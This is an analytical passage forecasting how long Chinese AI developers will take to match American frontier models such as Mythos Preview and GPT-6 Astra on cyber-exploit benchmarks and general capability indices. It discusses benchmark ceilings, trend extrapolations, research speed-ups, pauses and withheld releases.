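Most forecasters named a model that developers would match but didn't specify a test for deciding whether they had. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the two benchmarks that now separate the models best, came out after Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also has two checkpoints, which makes the target less clear. According to Epoch, the earlier one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, and some benchmark results describe it rather than the version that went to Glasswing partners. Forecasters will therefore be able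 to choose among several targets if they want to claim success in 2027.

Finally, some benchmark tasks are impossible, so even a perfect model would score below 100%, and scores start to saturate earlier than they appear to. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch that 60 to 70% of its flaws probably allow a full exploit in the default setting. If 65% of the 869 tasks that Z.ai reported are solvable, GPT-5.6 Sol's 293 successes are 52% of the solvable tasks and GLM-5.3's 130 are 23%. Excluding the impossible tasks raises the ratio of the American model's odds of success to GLM-5.3's from 2.9 to 3.6. For CyberGym, Epoch set the ceiling at 95% but suspected that it was lower.

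The available ranges also leave a gap in difficulty between The Last Ones and Zero Energy. A Chinese model somewhat better than Mythos Preview would probably finish the first and fail the second, so testers would learn little about how much better it was.

### Forecasts with stated probabilities

The most explicit probability forecast is about a general index rather than cyber skill. scaling01 defined a match as a score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, and extrapolated the trends of two Chinese companies and the national trend.

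| Trend | Central date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| All Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

Forecasts based on the fastest companies give a date more than two months earlier than forecasts based on the whole country. Choosing companies after seeing their results favours those that have been lucky, as scaling01 acknowledged. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which is estimated at 158 to 166. Z.ai gains about 16 points a year, so its date would be 2.2 months earlier if the true score were 158 and 3.7 months later if it were 166.

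The criterion is at least clear and public. A comparable question about cyber skill could be whether AISI or CAISI will report, before a fixed date, that a Chinese model finished The Last Ones in at least 30% of 50 attempts. It would have to specify the token budget, the Mythos Preview checkpoint that set the 30% rate, and how the question resolves if neither institute runs the test.

### What could change the lag

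Forecasters disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Mozilla fitted trends to time horizons on software tasks and found open models 4.4 months behind. It estimated that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, open models would catch up about 11 months after September 2026. scaling01's trend lines for open and closed models never cross. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The larger problem is that both forecasts extrapolate from a short run of data, and either side's pace may change.

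American companies would benefit most from using their own models to build the next ones if they kept the strongest models in-house, where rivals could not use them. If AI-assisted research made American progress 25% faster and Chinese progress no faster, Chinese developers would need a year to make the progress that American developers made in 9.6 months, so the lag would grow by 2.4 months a year. If American progress were 50% faster, the lag would grow by four months a year.

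There are signs that frontier models are improving faster. In late October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of Epoch's general index, just above two models that scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top score therefore rose about seven points in weeks, whereas the eight-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 took eight and a half months. Fable 5.2 also scored above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra. One model is not enough evidence to tell whether AI assistance caused the rise, and part of the rise may be noise.

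One test gives reason to doubt that models can do research on their own. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. But models that cannot replace researchers can still make them faster, and Epoch's staff do not train frontier models, so the test is weak evidence about the speed of research inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

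Chinese developers gained on the Americans while the Americans had better assistants, which is better evidence against a widening gap. scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's general index since about autumn 2025, but did not think the estimate was very good. Distillation may also explain part of the gain. Chinese engineers can use strong open-weight models, and some use Claude, so the American advantage is only the difference between the two sides' tools.

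**Pauses and withheld releases.** Amodei wrote in September that any slowdown in democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have". If every American developer stopped training for two months while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a lag of 6.5 months would fall to 4.5. Chinese developers would not match Mythos Preview any sooner, because it is a fixed target, and they might match it later, because they would have no new American model outputs to learn from.

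Actual pauses have been narrower than that. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August but still released the model the next month. Qian doubts that rivals could turn a slowdown into a lead, because a slowdown would not give them the chips or staff they lack. DeepSeek, for example, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

Withholding a finished model has a different effect, because its developer can still use it and rivals catch up only with models the public can buy. scaling01 suspected in July that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. The record scores since then fit that suspicion. If a Chinese model again appears to catch up while an American release is delayed, it makes sense to wait for that release before revising the estimated lag.

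The lag also depends on how easily others can copy the training method behind the next jump in capability. Reasoning models spread fast, with DeepSeek's R1 following OpenAI's o1-preview by 4.3 months on several general benchmarks. A new method could stay secret for longer if it left no trace in a model's outputs and employees did not take it to other firms.

A capability gain that comes from model size is harder to copy, because rivals need the chips as well as the training method. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has about ten trillion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench after Z.ai built it by further post-training an existing base model, which suggests that size was not the main cause of Mythos Preview's exploit skill. Size may still matter for whole attacks, where GLM-5.3 remains weaker. So far no American company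 has kept a cyber advantage to itself for long, and GPT-5.5 ended Mythos Preview's lead within weeks.

### When a rival might match GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The table adds three lags to that date. The third column shows how many times longer the best American model's time horizon would be by each resulting date if it keeps doubling every 4.7 months.

| Lag | Match with Astra | Frontier's lead at that date | What the lag assumes |
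|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early January 2027 | 1.8 times | CAISI's lag for GLM-5.3 holds, and Astra was no jump |
| 7 months | Early April 2027 | 2.8 times | The top of Epoch's and AISI's ranges holds, and Chinese flagships come out on time |
| 12 months | Early September 2027 | 5.9 times | A seven-month lag, plus one extra doubling because Astra was a jump |

The four-month case is unlikely. It requires a matching model within about a month, and Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 may not come out until 2027. It also assumes that Astra was an ordinary step, but Astra solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved.

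Seven months is possible if GLM-5.5 arrives early in the year with its cyber skills intact, or if DeepSeek produces something better. It also requires that the American rule on rented chips cause no delay. Matching could take 12 months even without further setbacks for Chinese developers, because the usual lag and one extra doubling already add up to 11.7 months. It could take longer if the chip rule also delays Moonshot's Kimi K4 beyond the middle of 2027.

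A separate estimate from the general index falls between the last two cases. Astra's score in October was at least 167, six points above the estimate for Mythos Preview. At the rates that scaling01 measured, Z.ai would need another 4.4 months after matching Mythos Preview, and Moonshot would need another 5.2 months. The central dates for matching Astra's score are then the middle of May 2027 for Z.ai and the end of May for Moonshot, eight to nine months after Astra's release. The slower national trend would put the date in the summer.

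How long rivals appear to take to match Astra will depend on the test used, as it did for Mythos Preview. Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview on an exploit benchmark after about four months, but no Chinese developer has been shown to match it on a whole cyber range after eight. If the same happens with Astra, a rival could claim parity on an exploit test in January 2027 and still be unable to solve the Zero Energy range in May. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so a Chinese model's match could also go unrecorded until AISI tests that model.
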